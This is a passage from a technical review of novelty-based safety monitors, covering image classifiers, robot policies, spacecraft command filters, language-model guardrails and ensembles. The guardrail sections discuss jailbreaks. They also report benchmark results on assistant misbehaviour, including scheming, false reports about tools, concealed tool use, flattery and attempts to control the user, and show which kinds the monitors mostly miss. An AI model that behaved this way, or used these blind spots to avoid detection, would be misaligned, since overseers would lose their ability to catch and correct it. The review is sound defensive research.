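Even when the embedding retains the difference, irrelevant variation may obscure it in the distance. Suppose a foreign input deviates by five standard deviations in one feature and is ordinary in all the others. A monitor that uses only that feature has an AUROC above 0.999. If it instead adds up squared deviations over 100 independent features, the AUROC falls to about 0.87, and over 1,000 features to about 0.65, because the other features add random variation. Image classifiers often have about 1,000 features.

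To measure this effect, Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the most informative directions. They computed the principal components of familiar and foreign embeddings together, then kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among their four models, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

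The gain depends on having the foreign data in advance. Choosing 32 components to detect ImageNet-OOD improved its detection, but made detection of texture images and of iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, much worse. Tuning a monitor on one kind of novelty can therefore weaken it against another. Two existing methods try to discount irrelevant features using only familiar data. On vision transformers, they improved little on the plain Mahalanobis score or did worse.

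Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, since they resemble cups, but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain on a broad set of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of their benchmarks but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones. A monitored system would therefore make more mistakes on inputs it could otherwise have handled.

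### Training the network to preserve distances

If feature collapse is the problem, one remedy is to forbid it during training. Distance-preserving methods require that the distance between two embeddings stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖, with a > 0.

The lower limit prevents the network from giving an unfamiliar input the same embedding as a familiar one. Three methods pursue this aim. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) penalises a network for responding too little or too much to changes in the input, then measures the distance to the nearest class centre. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) limits how far each layer can stretch distances. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises away from the training data, as in the earlier test on the digits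 0 and 7. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) limits the layers in the same way but fits a Gaussian to each class's embeddings after training.

The limit on stretching works through residual connections. A residual block outputs x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most c, with c below 1, the block multiplies them by between 1 − c and 1 + c. At c = 0.5, ten such blocks multiply distances by between about 0.001 and 58. Even a factor of 0.001 does no harm if it shrinks a feature uniformly, because the Mahalanobis distance rescales each feature by its spread. Networks also reduce the number of dimensions, which is a greater problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a ResNet-18 embedding has 512, and any continuous map from the larger space to the smaller must give some different images the same embedding.

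Distance between inputs is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Shifting a photograph of a cat by a few pixels can change the pixel values more than replacing the cat with a dog in the same pose. Li and colleagues point out that designers build image networks to ignore such shifts, which helps the networks generalise. A network that preserved every pixel difference would keep enough information to detect any novelty, but also the irrelevant variation that makes a distance score fail.

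The evidence for these methods comes mainly from small problems. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, note that detectors with a separate Gaussian for each class have worked in small-scale set-ups with modified training, but that attempts to adapt them to already trained ImageNet models have so far failed. Distance-preserving training might still work at scale, but the best embeddings tend to come from very large pretrained models, which most developers cannot afford to retrain.

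### Normalising the features

Müller and Hein's own remedy requires no retraining. They divide each embedding by its length before computing the class averages, the covariance and the distance:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖.

The reason is that embeddings from many networks vary far more in length than Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance would. Suppose that, along one direction, one class has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, while another has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the classes are equally common, their shared variance is about 4.6. A blank image with a feature value of 0 then has a squared distance of only about 0.9 from the second class, so it looks ordinary. Using that class's own variance, the squared distance would be 16.

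This explains why the Mahalanobis score failed on some synthetic images that should be easy to detect, such as plain black or single-colour pictures. With three different networks, it missed more than a tenth of the images on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds tested. Such pictures produce weak activations and therefore short embeddings. After normalisation, none of the three networks missed more than a tenth of the images of any kind. Glow had also given constant-colour images its highest likelihoods, so an alarm based on embeddings can miss the same images as one based on likelihoods, though for a different reason.

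Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models on five sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives each monitor's average miss rate when it accepts 95% of familiar images (a 5% false-alarm rate).

| Score | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis with normalised features | 34.9% |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions already had embeddings of fairly uniform length, as the explanation predicts. The benefit varied a lot. The miss rate fell from 27.8% to 18.8% for one large ConvNeXt model but hardly changed for some others.

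The choice of network matters as much as the choice of score, and accuracy is a poor basis for choosing one. On NINCO, a dataset whose creators excluded familiar objects, the plain Mahalanobis score missed 58.2% of images with a network that was 87.1% accurate on ImageNet, but 31.3% with one that was 84.5% accurate. Normalisation reduced the more accurate network's miss rate to 31.3% as well.

False alarms were also spread unevenly across classes. With the first network, the familiar images that the plain score flagged came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, or 728 after normalisation. A monitor can therefore meet an overall false-alarm target of 5% while flagging some kinds of acceptable input much more often than others.

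Müller and Hein attribute the improvement to a better Gaussian fit, and their measurements confirm that the fit improves. But Li and colleagues improved detection in an experiment by making the fit worse. Perhaps normalisation helps mainly because it removes length, an irrelevant feature that had dominated the distance. In that case, the better fit would be a side effect, and developers could not rely on fit to predict which monitor will detect more.

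### Larger models and broader pretraining

Training on broader data tends to make a network learn more distinctions. For example, a classifier trained on many breeds of dog is unlikely to confuse dogs with cats. In Müller and Hein's comparison, pretraining the large ConvNeXt model on ImageNet-21K, a much bigger dataset with more classes, cut its miss rate with normalised features from 36.2% to 18.8%. The best of the 44 models, also pretrained on a large dataset, missed 17.7% of unfamiliar images.

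Part of this benefit may arise because the pretraining data included the "unfamiliar" objects. Li and colleagues evaluated 54 models and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn from ImageNet-21K, while their accuracy on familiar images was almost unchanged. This is encouraging for safety monitors that need to detect hazards resembling something in the pretraining data, but it is weaker evidence that they would detect hazards that nobody has photographed.

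Larger models did not close the gap in their tests either. The largest was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data without labels. On ImageNet-OOD, its oracle still fell more than 5% short of perfect separation, and that error had shrunk very slowly as models grew. The best practical score remained well below the oracle, and choosing the right components recovered much of the difference. Larger models therefore retain more of the information needed to detect hazards, but a monitor still has to find that information without examples of the hazard.

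### Robot policies

Novelty scores are better suited to a robot that repeats one task in one workplace than to a classifier that might be given any photograph. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) monitors vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a short sequence of robot movements. The models are fine-tuned on successful demonstrations of the task, so the reference data closely match normal operation.

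The monitor computes a Mahalanobis distance on the features just before the output. These models generate movements from random noise, which would also make the features vary, so the monitor uses the same noise sample every time. It keeps a separate average and covariance for each position in the sequence and takes the largest distance. On a task called Mixer, using separate statistics raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.74 to 0.98 for one of the models. A perfect detector scores 1 on this measure, and a random detector's score equals the share of runs that fail.

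The monitor's second check is for erratic plans. Consecutive plans overlap in time, and the monitor measures how much they differ during the overlap, relative to the robot's speed. It raises an alarm if either check's score exceeds its threshold. Together the checks add at most 3 milliseconds to each decision.

Seligmann and colleagues tested this on six real tasks with two models, X-VLA and the larger π0.5, using about 80 runs for each combination of task and model. The target was whether the robot failed, which is closer to what a safety monitor needs than whether an image came from another dataset. They set the thresholds from 20 successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Selected results show how much the Mahalanobis check varies.

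| Model and task | Failures caught by distance | Failures caught by plan check | Failures caught by either | False alarms from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, Drawer | 96% | 40% | 96% | 7% |
| X-VLA, Blocks | 7% | 47% | 52% | 0% |
| π0.5, Blocks | 3% | 82% | 82% | 14% |
| π0.5, Drawer | 61% | 50% | 69% | 33% |
| π0.5, Kitchen | 1% | 89% | 89% | 12% |
| π0.5, Mixer | 24% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

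One unusual success can raise a threshold set from only 20 runs so far that the monitor misses nearly all failures, so some of the low detection rates reflect calibration more than the score itself. On Blocks with X-VLA, for instance, the distance caught only 7% of failures, although its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.83. The test sets were also small and sometimes unbalanced. On one task with X-VLA, about 98% of the test runs were failures, so the false-alarm rate is almost meaningless.

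A larger simulated benchmark has enough runs, but the distance's performance still depends on the model. At the chosen threshold, the distance caught every X-VLA failure in each of the four task groups, but only 20% to 44% of π0.5 failures in the same groups. A developer therefore can't assume that a distance check validated on one model will work on its replacement.

Feature quality seems to matter more than the distance formula. Seligmann and colleagues replaced the Mahalanobis distance with two learned novelty detectors, and neither detected failures faster and more precisely on average. But when they gave one of the detectors features computed with changing random noise, its area under the precision–recall curve on π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

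The combined monitor worked better than either check alone because the distance tends to catch a robot that endlessly repeats a failed movement, while the plan check catches jerky, inconsistent motion. Combining scores does not always help, however. When Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to a classifier's confidence, the combination improved detection on textures for some models but gave no clear advantage on other foreign datasets. Seligmann and colleagues note that both of their checks can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, since its features and plans may look normal.

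### Spacecraft commands

*Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler task, in which a system turns written commands into flight paths around another spacecraft. The system supports six kinds of manoeuvre, such as approaching the target and circling it. A small language model embeds each command, and the monitor measures the embedding's Mahalanobis distance to each of the six groups of training commands. The monitor rejects the command if even the nearest group is too far away.

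Takubo and colleagues tested the monitor with two kinds of unsupported command they had invented, one to collide with the target and the other to grasp it and stop its rotation. They mixed 200 templates for these with 2,000 valid commands that the system had not seen. The monitor rejected every invented command and classified nearly all the valid ones correctly.

The 200 invented commands all expressed one of two ideas, and GPT-4o wrote both the valid and the invented commands. Zero misses would put the true miss rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence only if the 200 were independent samples of everything an operator might wrongly ask for. The result shows that these two ideas are far from the six supported ones in embedding space, but not how well the method would handle a real operator who phrases a supported manoeuvre unusually or asks for something only slightly different. The user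 also has to choose the threshold.

Monitoring is easier here because the list of acceptable commands is short and fixed. The spacecraft system can reliably carry out only six kinds of manoeuvre, so it should reject an unfamiliar command even when the command is harmless. By contrast, a camera on a public road often records unfamiliar but harmless scenes, and the car has to keep driving. A command with familiar wording can still be dangerous, such as an ordinary approach command that specifies an unsafe distance. To catch such commands, the spacecraft system relies on a separate optimisation step, rather than the embedding, to check the flight path against the safety constraints.

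## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the inappropriate ones

The spacecraft system can treat an unfamiliar command as a forbidden one because it supports only six manoeuvres. Most systems have to accept a much wider range of inputs, so a monitor that stops unfamiliar ones relies on premise 4, that these are the inputs it should stop. Language models are good for testing this premise because people can judge whether a request is acceptable without knowing how common it is. An inappropriate request is one that the system should refuse or refer to a person, however ordinary it looks.

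### Four kinds of request

Consider a toll-road company's customer-service assistant. Its monitor compares each request with a store of past customer questions in English.

| | Acceptable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | "Why was I charged twice on Tuesday?" | "Send my neighbour's invoices to my address from now on." |
| Unfamiliar | The question about the double charge, in Swahili | "Write a letter threatening my landlord." |

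A novelty alarm correctly handles the threatening letter and the English question about the double charge. But it raises a false alarm on the Swahili question and misses the request for the neighbour's invoices, which reads like a routine change of address.

Better novelty detection can't fix these two errors. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,400 are familiar and acceptable, 500 unfamiliar and acceptable, 60 familiar and inappropriate, and 40 unfamiliar and inappropriate. A monitor that recognises unfamiliar requests perfectly flags 540, of which 500 are harmless, and misses 60 of the 100 inappropriate ones. If a is the share of inappropriate requests that are unfamiliar, and b is the same share for acceptable requests, this monitor has

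AUROC = ½ ( 1 + a − b ).

Here a is 0.4 and b is about 0.05, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. The AUROC would be 0.5 if both kinds of request were unfamiliar equally often, and lower if inappropriate requests were unfamiliar less often than appropriate ones. A perfect novelty detector's AUROC therefore depends on what people ask and which reference data the developer chose.

### Text length as a hidden cue

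Inappropriate texts can also look novel for a trivial reason, such as being longer than the acceptable ones. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested this on four collections of text with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The inappropriate texts were toxic messages to chatbots (ToxicChat), hateful tweets (HateSpeech), spam text messages (Spam) and prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules (Jailbreak). The acceptable texts in each collection were the reference.

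The spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as the ordinary messages, and the jailbreaks 3.3 times as long as the ordinary prompts. To correct for this, Saghir sorted the texts into bins by length and drew equal numbers of acceptable and inappropriate texts from each bin. The table gives the AUROC of two scores before and after matching. Input-D²H, which Saghir adapted from a method for checking generated answers, combines how widely the model's representations of a text scatter with how much they shift between layers. The trajectory distance is a Mahalanobis distance on nine features that describe how the model's representation of a text changes from layer to layer.

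| Data | Input-D²H, all texts | Input-D²H, matched | Trajectory distance, all texts | Trajectory distance, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Jailbreak | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| HateSpeech | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

On Spam, Input-D²H was barely better than chance among messages of similar length, although it looked like an excellent detector without length matching. But matching raised a third score in the same comparison from 0.528 to 0.805 on Spam.

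For the trajectory distance, matching kept only 30% of the Spam texts, so the matched result applies only to messages of lengths found in both groups. A deployed monitor could legitimately use length if the length difference persisted in real traffic, but the 0.919 is not evidence that the model has detected something about the content of spam.

### When inappropriate texts look more normal

On ToxicChat and HateSpeech, the trajectory distance scores below 0.5 with or without matching, so inappropriate texts tend to be closer to the reference than acceptable ones.

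The nine features contain information about whether a text is hateful or toxic, but ranking texts by their distance from the acceptable ones tends to put them in the wrong order. On held-out HateSpeech texts of matched length, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples with the same features reached 0.644. On ToxicChat, the figures were 0.457 and 0.656.

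Saghir explains the reversal with an identity. Let μ be the centre of the reference texts and P the inverse of their covariance matrix. For any group of texts with centre ν and covariance C,

average squared distance = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + Tr( PC ).

This follows from splitting each text's deviation from μ into its deviation from its group's centre and that centre's deviation from μ. The cross term vanishes when the sum is squared and averaged, so the average squared distance is the displacement of the group's centre plus the group's spread.

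Suppose there are nine features, rescaled so that familiar texts have a variance of 1 in each and no correlation between them. The average squared distance of familiar texts from their centre is then 9. If an inappropriate group's centre is a squared distance of 4 from the familiar centre, but the group's variance is only 0.4 in each feature, its average is 4 + 9 × 0.4 = 7.6. By this measure, the inappropriate group looks more normal than the familiar texts. If both groups are Gaussian, using the distance to detect inappropriate texts gives an AUROC of about 0.41. A classifier trained on labelled texts could instead measure how far each text lies in the direction of the inappropriate group's centre, and would reach about 0.95.

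The same thing happened in the real data. On held-out HateSpeech texts, the hateful group's centre was further from the reference than the acceptable group's, by 0.38 in squared distance, but its spread was smaller by 2.08. Glow's high likelihoods for house numbers had a similar cause. Spam had both a more distant centre (by 5.09) and a larger spread (by 4.33), so its ranking was correct. Saghir does not explain why hateful texts cluster more tightly. It may be because they cover a narrower range of subjects than acceptable tweets do.

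To test the explanation, Saghir moved the inappropriate points towards or away from their own centre until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on ToxicChat, but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 on held-out Spam. This confirms that spread affects the ranking in both directions. The adjustment can't be used as a fix because it requires knowing which texts are inappropriate.

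Reversing the alarm so that it flags the texts closest to the reference would not work either. The score on HateSpeech would rise to 0.556, but the score on Spam would fall to 0.258. A developer could use labelled examples to choose the direction for each kind of text, but the main attraction of a novelty alarm is that it doesn't need them.

### How general the reversal is

Saghir chose the nine features using labels from the same four collections, so the reversal might have been an accident of that choice. Choosing the features again without the collection under test left all four results on the same side of 0.5. Switching to other language models also left the results on that side in 19 of 20 comparisons across five models, and the exception was exactly at chance. All five models are small, with at most four billion parameters.

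The reversal also appeared in two tests on new data. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments rated for toxicity, the distance had an AUROC of 0.467 (95% confidence interval 0.448 to 0.487). An earlier validation stage had been inconclusive, and Saghir fixed the features and the direction of the score before processing the final test set. On tweets labelled for irony, the distance scored 0.435, while a classifier trained on the same features with labels scored 0.614. Irony isn't inappropriate, so this result suggests that the reversal can happen with any group of texts that clusters tightly.

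The reversal does not happen with every group. Of ten further evaluations, five were clearly above chance, five were inconclusive and none showed a significant reversal. Jailbreak also stayed above 0.5 in the main tests, but its result is less secure than Spam's. Its held-out AUROC of 0.657 is based on 18 matched texts in each group, and replacing the Mahalanobis distance with an ordinary distance reduced it to 0.421. The harmless and jailbreak prompts in that collection also came from different sources, so the score may partly be separating them by source.

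Saghir's results with a simpler score show most clearly that detecting novelty is different from detecting inappropriateness. This score was the distance to the nearest reference texts, using the averaged output of the model's last layer. Its AUROC was 0.904 for separating sports news from world news and 0.891 on held-out Spam, but 0.302 on ToxicChat, a stronger reversal than that of the trajectory distance. A developer who validated the score on news topics would have had no warning that it ranks toxic messages as more normal than non-toxic ones. Choosing a different algorithm may not help on every dataset. Li, Li and colleagues compared 19 anomaly detectors on eight text datasets in *NLP-ADBench*, and by Saghir's account no single method was best on all of them.

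### Guardrails built on novelty

The opposing view is that safety systems should rely more on novelty. Most guardrails, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs, are classifiers trained on labelled harmful text. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that such classifiers will always lag behind attackers, who need only find something absent from the training set. They reason that acceptable requests occupy a fairly compact region of embedding space, and that a harmful prompt has to depart from typical language to exploit a model's weaknesses. If so, a developer would need to describe only the acceptable region.

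The T3 guardrail learns from about 40,000 safe requests to AI assistants and no harmful ones. Three embedding models convert each new text into vectors. For each model, T3 computes four statistics from nearest neighbours, such as how many safe reference texts have the new text in their neighbourhood. A density model fitted to the same statistics for safe texts then scores how anomalous the new text is.

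Ganguly and colleagues compared T3 with other guardrails on a wide range of harmful text. The table shows selected results for one version of T3 and for PolyGuard, a classifier trained on labelled examples of harm. The false-alarm rates are measured at the point where each guardrail catches 95% of the harmful texts.

| Harmful texts | T3 AUROC | T3 false alarms | PolyGuard AUROC | PolyGuard false alarms |
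|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.783 | 53.2% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 0.790 | 54.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.867 | 66.5% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.807 | 72.7% |
| XSTest (plainly worded unsafe requests) | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.801 | 87.1% |

The first three rows are strong evidence that T3 separates these texts from ordinary requests to an assistant. But on Civil Comments, the commercial toxicity classifier Perspective API did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.971 and 14.1% false alarms. On the last two rows, T3 did only a little better than chance, and its AUROC was well below PolyGuard's, as one would expect if many harmful requests look familiar.

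It is also unclear how much of T3's success comes from detecting harm. In these comparisons, the harmful texts came from each benchmark and the safe texts from the assistant requests, so the two groups could differ in source, subject, style and length. A detector that only recognised tweets would do very well on OffensEval. Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.98 in each of 14 languages for a guardrail trained only on English, and interpret this as evidence that its signal of harm does not depend on language. But unless the safe texts are in those languages too, a detector could get the same result by recognising text that isn't English.

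Both studies tried to detect toxic comments from the Civil Comments collection, and they obtained AUROCs of 0.968 and 0.467. The gap could come from their different models and scores, or from the different texts they used as acceptable examples. Saghir used non-toxic comments from the same collection, matched for length, while Ganguly and colleagues used requests to an assistant. A moderator of a comment section needs Saghir's comparison. The comparison by Ganguly and colleagues may be closer to real use for an assistant that rarely receives anything like an online comment.

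Two results count against the idea that T3 detects only the source. Its false-alarm rate stayed between 22% and 25% on OR-Bench, a set of requests that are safe but sound risky, although the rate for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, was 15%. And several older novelty scores did very badly on the same comparisons, though they should have done well if a difference in source were enough for any score to succeed. One had an AUROC of 0.106 on a set of hateful tweets, which is a strong separation in the wrong direction, much like the reversals that Saghir found.

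T3 may avoid such reversals because two of its four statistics count the safe reference texts inside the new text's neighbourhood, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the other texts under test. If a benchmark contains many similar harmful texts, each has close neighbours, so its neighbourhood is small and contains few safe texts. T3 can therefore detect a tight cluster that a distance score would rank as normal. This advantage could shrink in deployment, where a harmful request usually arrives among harmless ones rather than alongside hundreds of similar requests.

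Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, use novelty more narrowly, to select prompts for updating a guardrail. They worked with a toll-road operator whose assistant answers open-ended questions, and were concerned about new jailbreaks. In a preliminary test, Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe requests but only 12% to 50% of the same requests in jailbreak form, depending on which of three formats was used. Their guardrail is a small classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe. It also measures each prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt. If both distances are too large, the guardrail treats the prompt as new and uses it to update the classifier.

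Under this arrangement, the classifier handles familiar unsafe requests, so the novelty score does not have to catch them. Yang and colleagues report that the detector found 95.5% of unseen jailbreaks, and that 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The classifier needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence against a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard.

These figures don't show that novelty alone is enough to detect jailbreaks, because the training set included jailbreaks as examples of what should look unfamiliar, a form of outlier exposure. Length could also have contributed, as it did to the apparent success of Input-D²H on Saghir's jailbreaks. The F1 score of 96.1% that Yang and colleagues emphasise doesn't show whether it did here. The updates could also teach the system to block harmless new questions if it treated every unfamiliar prompt as an attack.

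### Adding a distance score to a safety classifier

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this combination more carefully in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Commercial safety classifiers have been trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a new one to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of misbehaviour. They used these seven as the test sets of their benchmark, MOOD.

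They then added a Mahalanobis distance, measured from the safe training conversations, to the classifier's score. They chose the distance's weight without using any of the seven test sets, and set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations triggered the alarm. The table shows the share of each kind of misbehaviour that the monitor caught, using a nine-billion-parameter model.

| Misbehaviour by the assistant | Classifier alone | Classifier and distance |
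|---|---|---|
| Compliance with jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Concealed use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |

The distance improved the result in every row. Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 38.8% to 44.8%, but those averages include familiar unsafe conversations. For the seven new kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. Even the improved monitor missed more than nine in ten conversations involving concealed tool use, false reports about tools or insecure code. Feng and colleagues' explanation amounts to feature collapse.

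Most of the gain also depended on labelled examples of harm. The distance in the table uses features from the safety classifier, which had learned to separate safe from unsafe conversations. When Feng and colleagues instead used features from the original language model, the average over the seven kinds reached 32.7% at best, only 1.4 points above the classifier alone. The distance may therefore work partly by reusing what the classifier learned about harm.

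The benchmark also tests harmless novelty, using 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. With the distance added, it flagged 98.4% of them, although it caught only 1.8% of the conversations containing insecure code.

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference data cut these false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the share of misbehaviour caught. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove harmless novelties after checking them. This is an advantage of distance scores over methods that need retraining, but someone has to notice each group of affected users first, and 7.6% is still well above the intended 1%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was a better compromise. Combined with the classifier, it caught an average of 36.3% across the seven kinds and flagged 10.9%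 of the Swahili conversations before any correction.

The obvious alternative is to train the classifier on more kinds of harm. Feng and colleagues added six of the seven kinds to the training data and tested on the remaining one. With their smallest Gemma model, the classifier caught 70% of scheming, up from 14%, but only 8% of false reports about tools, up from 0.1%. Since the extra training data did little for some new kinds of harm, novelty scores could still help where labelled examples are lacking. Length is unlikely to explain the results, since Feng and colleagues checked that simple measures such as length and complexity do not easily separate their test sets from the training data.

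### False answers that look typical

The mismatch can be even greater for a model's own output. A hallucination is a statement that the model's sources or training do not support, and a system should not pass it on to users. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores across the twelve combinations of four datasets and three older language models. The datasets covered summaries and answers based on supplied documents, short factual answers, long factual answers, and questions about things that do not exist.

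Scores that measure how far an answer's internal representation lies from reference data were among the worst. The Mahalanobis distance and a variant that corrects for a background distribution each ranked in the bottom five in ten of the twelve combinations, and another density score did so in seven. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that the model generates false answers in the same way as true ones, so the false ones need not look unusual. If so, a better measure of distance would not necessarily separate these inappropriate but familiar-looking outputs from the true answers.

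Scores based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words generally did better, but no score was reliable everywhere. When answering from supplied documents, the largest model hallucinated in 27% of its shortest answers and 85% of its longest. Counting the words and word fragments in an answer gave an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than that of any uncertainty score.

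## Ensembles as an alternative source of uncertainty

Most of the scores discussed so far come from a single trained model. An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, usually on the same data but from different random starting weights. At run time, every member processes the input, and the system averages their predictions. A monitor can use the differences between the predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

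### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

The usual measure of a classifier's uncertainty is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes. It is 0 bits when one class is certain and 1 bit when two classes are equally likely. If p_m is the prediction of member m and p̄ is the average prediction, then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + disagreement.

The average entropy is how unsure the members are individually, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The rest of the total entropy is the disagreement between members, which measures epistemic uncertainty. This disagreement is the mutual information between the class and the choice of model. It is zero when all members make the same prediction and positive otherwise.

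Suppose two models estimate the probability that a speed-limit sign reads 30 rather than 80.

| Model A | Model B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first row, the sign might be blurred, and both models have learned that such a blur could hide either number. In the second, the models give different answers with high confidence, so at least one of them is wrong. The average prediction is 50% in both rows, so a monitor that uses only the average cannot distinguish them. The last row shows the method's main weakness, which is that if the sign actually reads 80, both models are confidently wrong but their disagreement is still zero.

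For continuous predictions, Seo and colleagues subtract entropies in the same way but use a different kind of entropy, one with an exact formula for Gaussians. For two members that predict the same variance σ² and means a distance d apart, the formula reduces to

disagreement = −ln[ ( 1 + exp(−d²/4σ²) ) / 2 ].

With d = 2 and σ² = 1, this is 0.38. If both members predict much more noise, with σ² = 16, it falls to 0.03, although the means are just as far apart. The variance of the means, a simpler score, would be the same in both cases.

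### Why members disagree on unfamiliar inputs

Training pushes an ensemble's members towards the same answers on the training data, but they can still differ elsewhere, like the two encoders that had equal training scores but different σ away from the data. An ensemble compares several such solutions. A single encoder's posterior width can't capture their disagreement, because it is computed from only one set of weights.

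More training can remove disagreement among ensemble members, but not noise. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, point out that members learn to agree on the distribution of a random outcome. If they all learn that a coin lands heads half the time, they don't disagree about the coin, even if each toss is unpredictable.

The survey *World Models* (2026) rightly describes disagreement among ensemble members as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. The members share training data, an architecture and an objective, so they can make the same mistake without disagreeing. Averaging five Glow models still gave images of house numbers high likelihoods. If the members also share an embedding, none of them can use a feature that the embedding has lost.

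### Comparisons with other scores, and their cost

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017, and Ovadia and colleagues benchmarked uncertainty estimates under shifted data in 2019. Liu and colleagues cite this early work to support using disagreement among ensemble members as a robust measure of uncertainty, and to argue that the variance of predictions should grow away from the training data. Most of the recent tests are on world models, where the ensemble members predict the next latent state of a scene.

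A full ensemble of M models takes about M times as much computation to train and run as a single model. It takes less computation to train one world model, freeze it, and add several small networks that predict its next latent state. Seo and colleagues use five or ten such networks. Computing the latent state and its uncertainty takes less than 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer, and the ensemble needs 2–4 GB of graphics memory. In their tests, this approach worked slightly better than training several versions of the transition model. However, they acknowledge that the separate networks may not faithfully reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

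In their first experiment, Seo and colleagues compared ensemble disagreement with other scores on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and can only steer. They trained the world model on 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden region. They then used each score to build a safety filter and checked each filter's judgements against the exact solution.

| Score | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Drives that stayed safe |
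|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 5% | 7% | 97% |
| Variance of the means | 3% | 11% | 94% |
| Largest noise variance any member predicts | 12% | 22% | 79% |
| Density of state and action | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| Density of state alone | 44% | 1% | 64% |

The predicted noise variance is the closest equivalent here to posterior width, and it did clearly worse than both scores that compare ensemble members. But the test favours all novelty scores, because the training drives left out exactly the forbidden region, which makes Premise 4 true by construction.

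Ensembles did much worse in a test that Wen, Xu and colleagues reported in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026). They trained agents in a maze, opened a door that had been sealed during training, and measured how well each score separated views of the new room from familiar views. Three complete copies of DreamerV3, a widely used world model, had an AUROC of only 0.21 and used three times the compute of one copy. The small-network version scored 0.33. The new room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, so the copies could each make a sharp prediction about it and agree.

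### The unlimited-data argument

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not detect novelty. Their argument has four steps:

1. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are correct, given a limited training set.
2. As familiar data accumulate, fewer settings of the weights remain plausible. With unlimited data only one remains, so all members make the same prediction on every input.
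3. Unfamiliar inputs still exist. A classifier trained on every possible photograph of airplanes, dogs and trucks could still receive one of a giraffe.
4. Disagreement would then be zero on inputs that are certainly novel, so it cannot be a measure of novelty.

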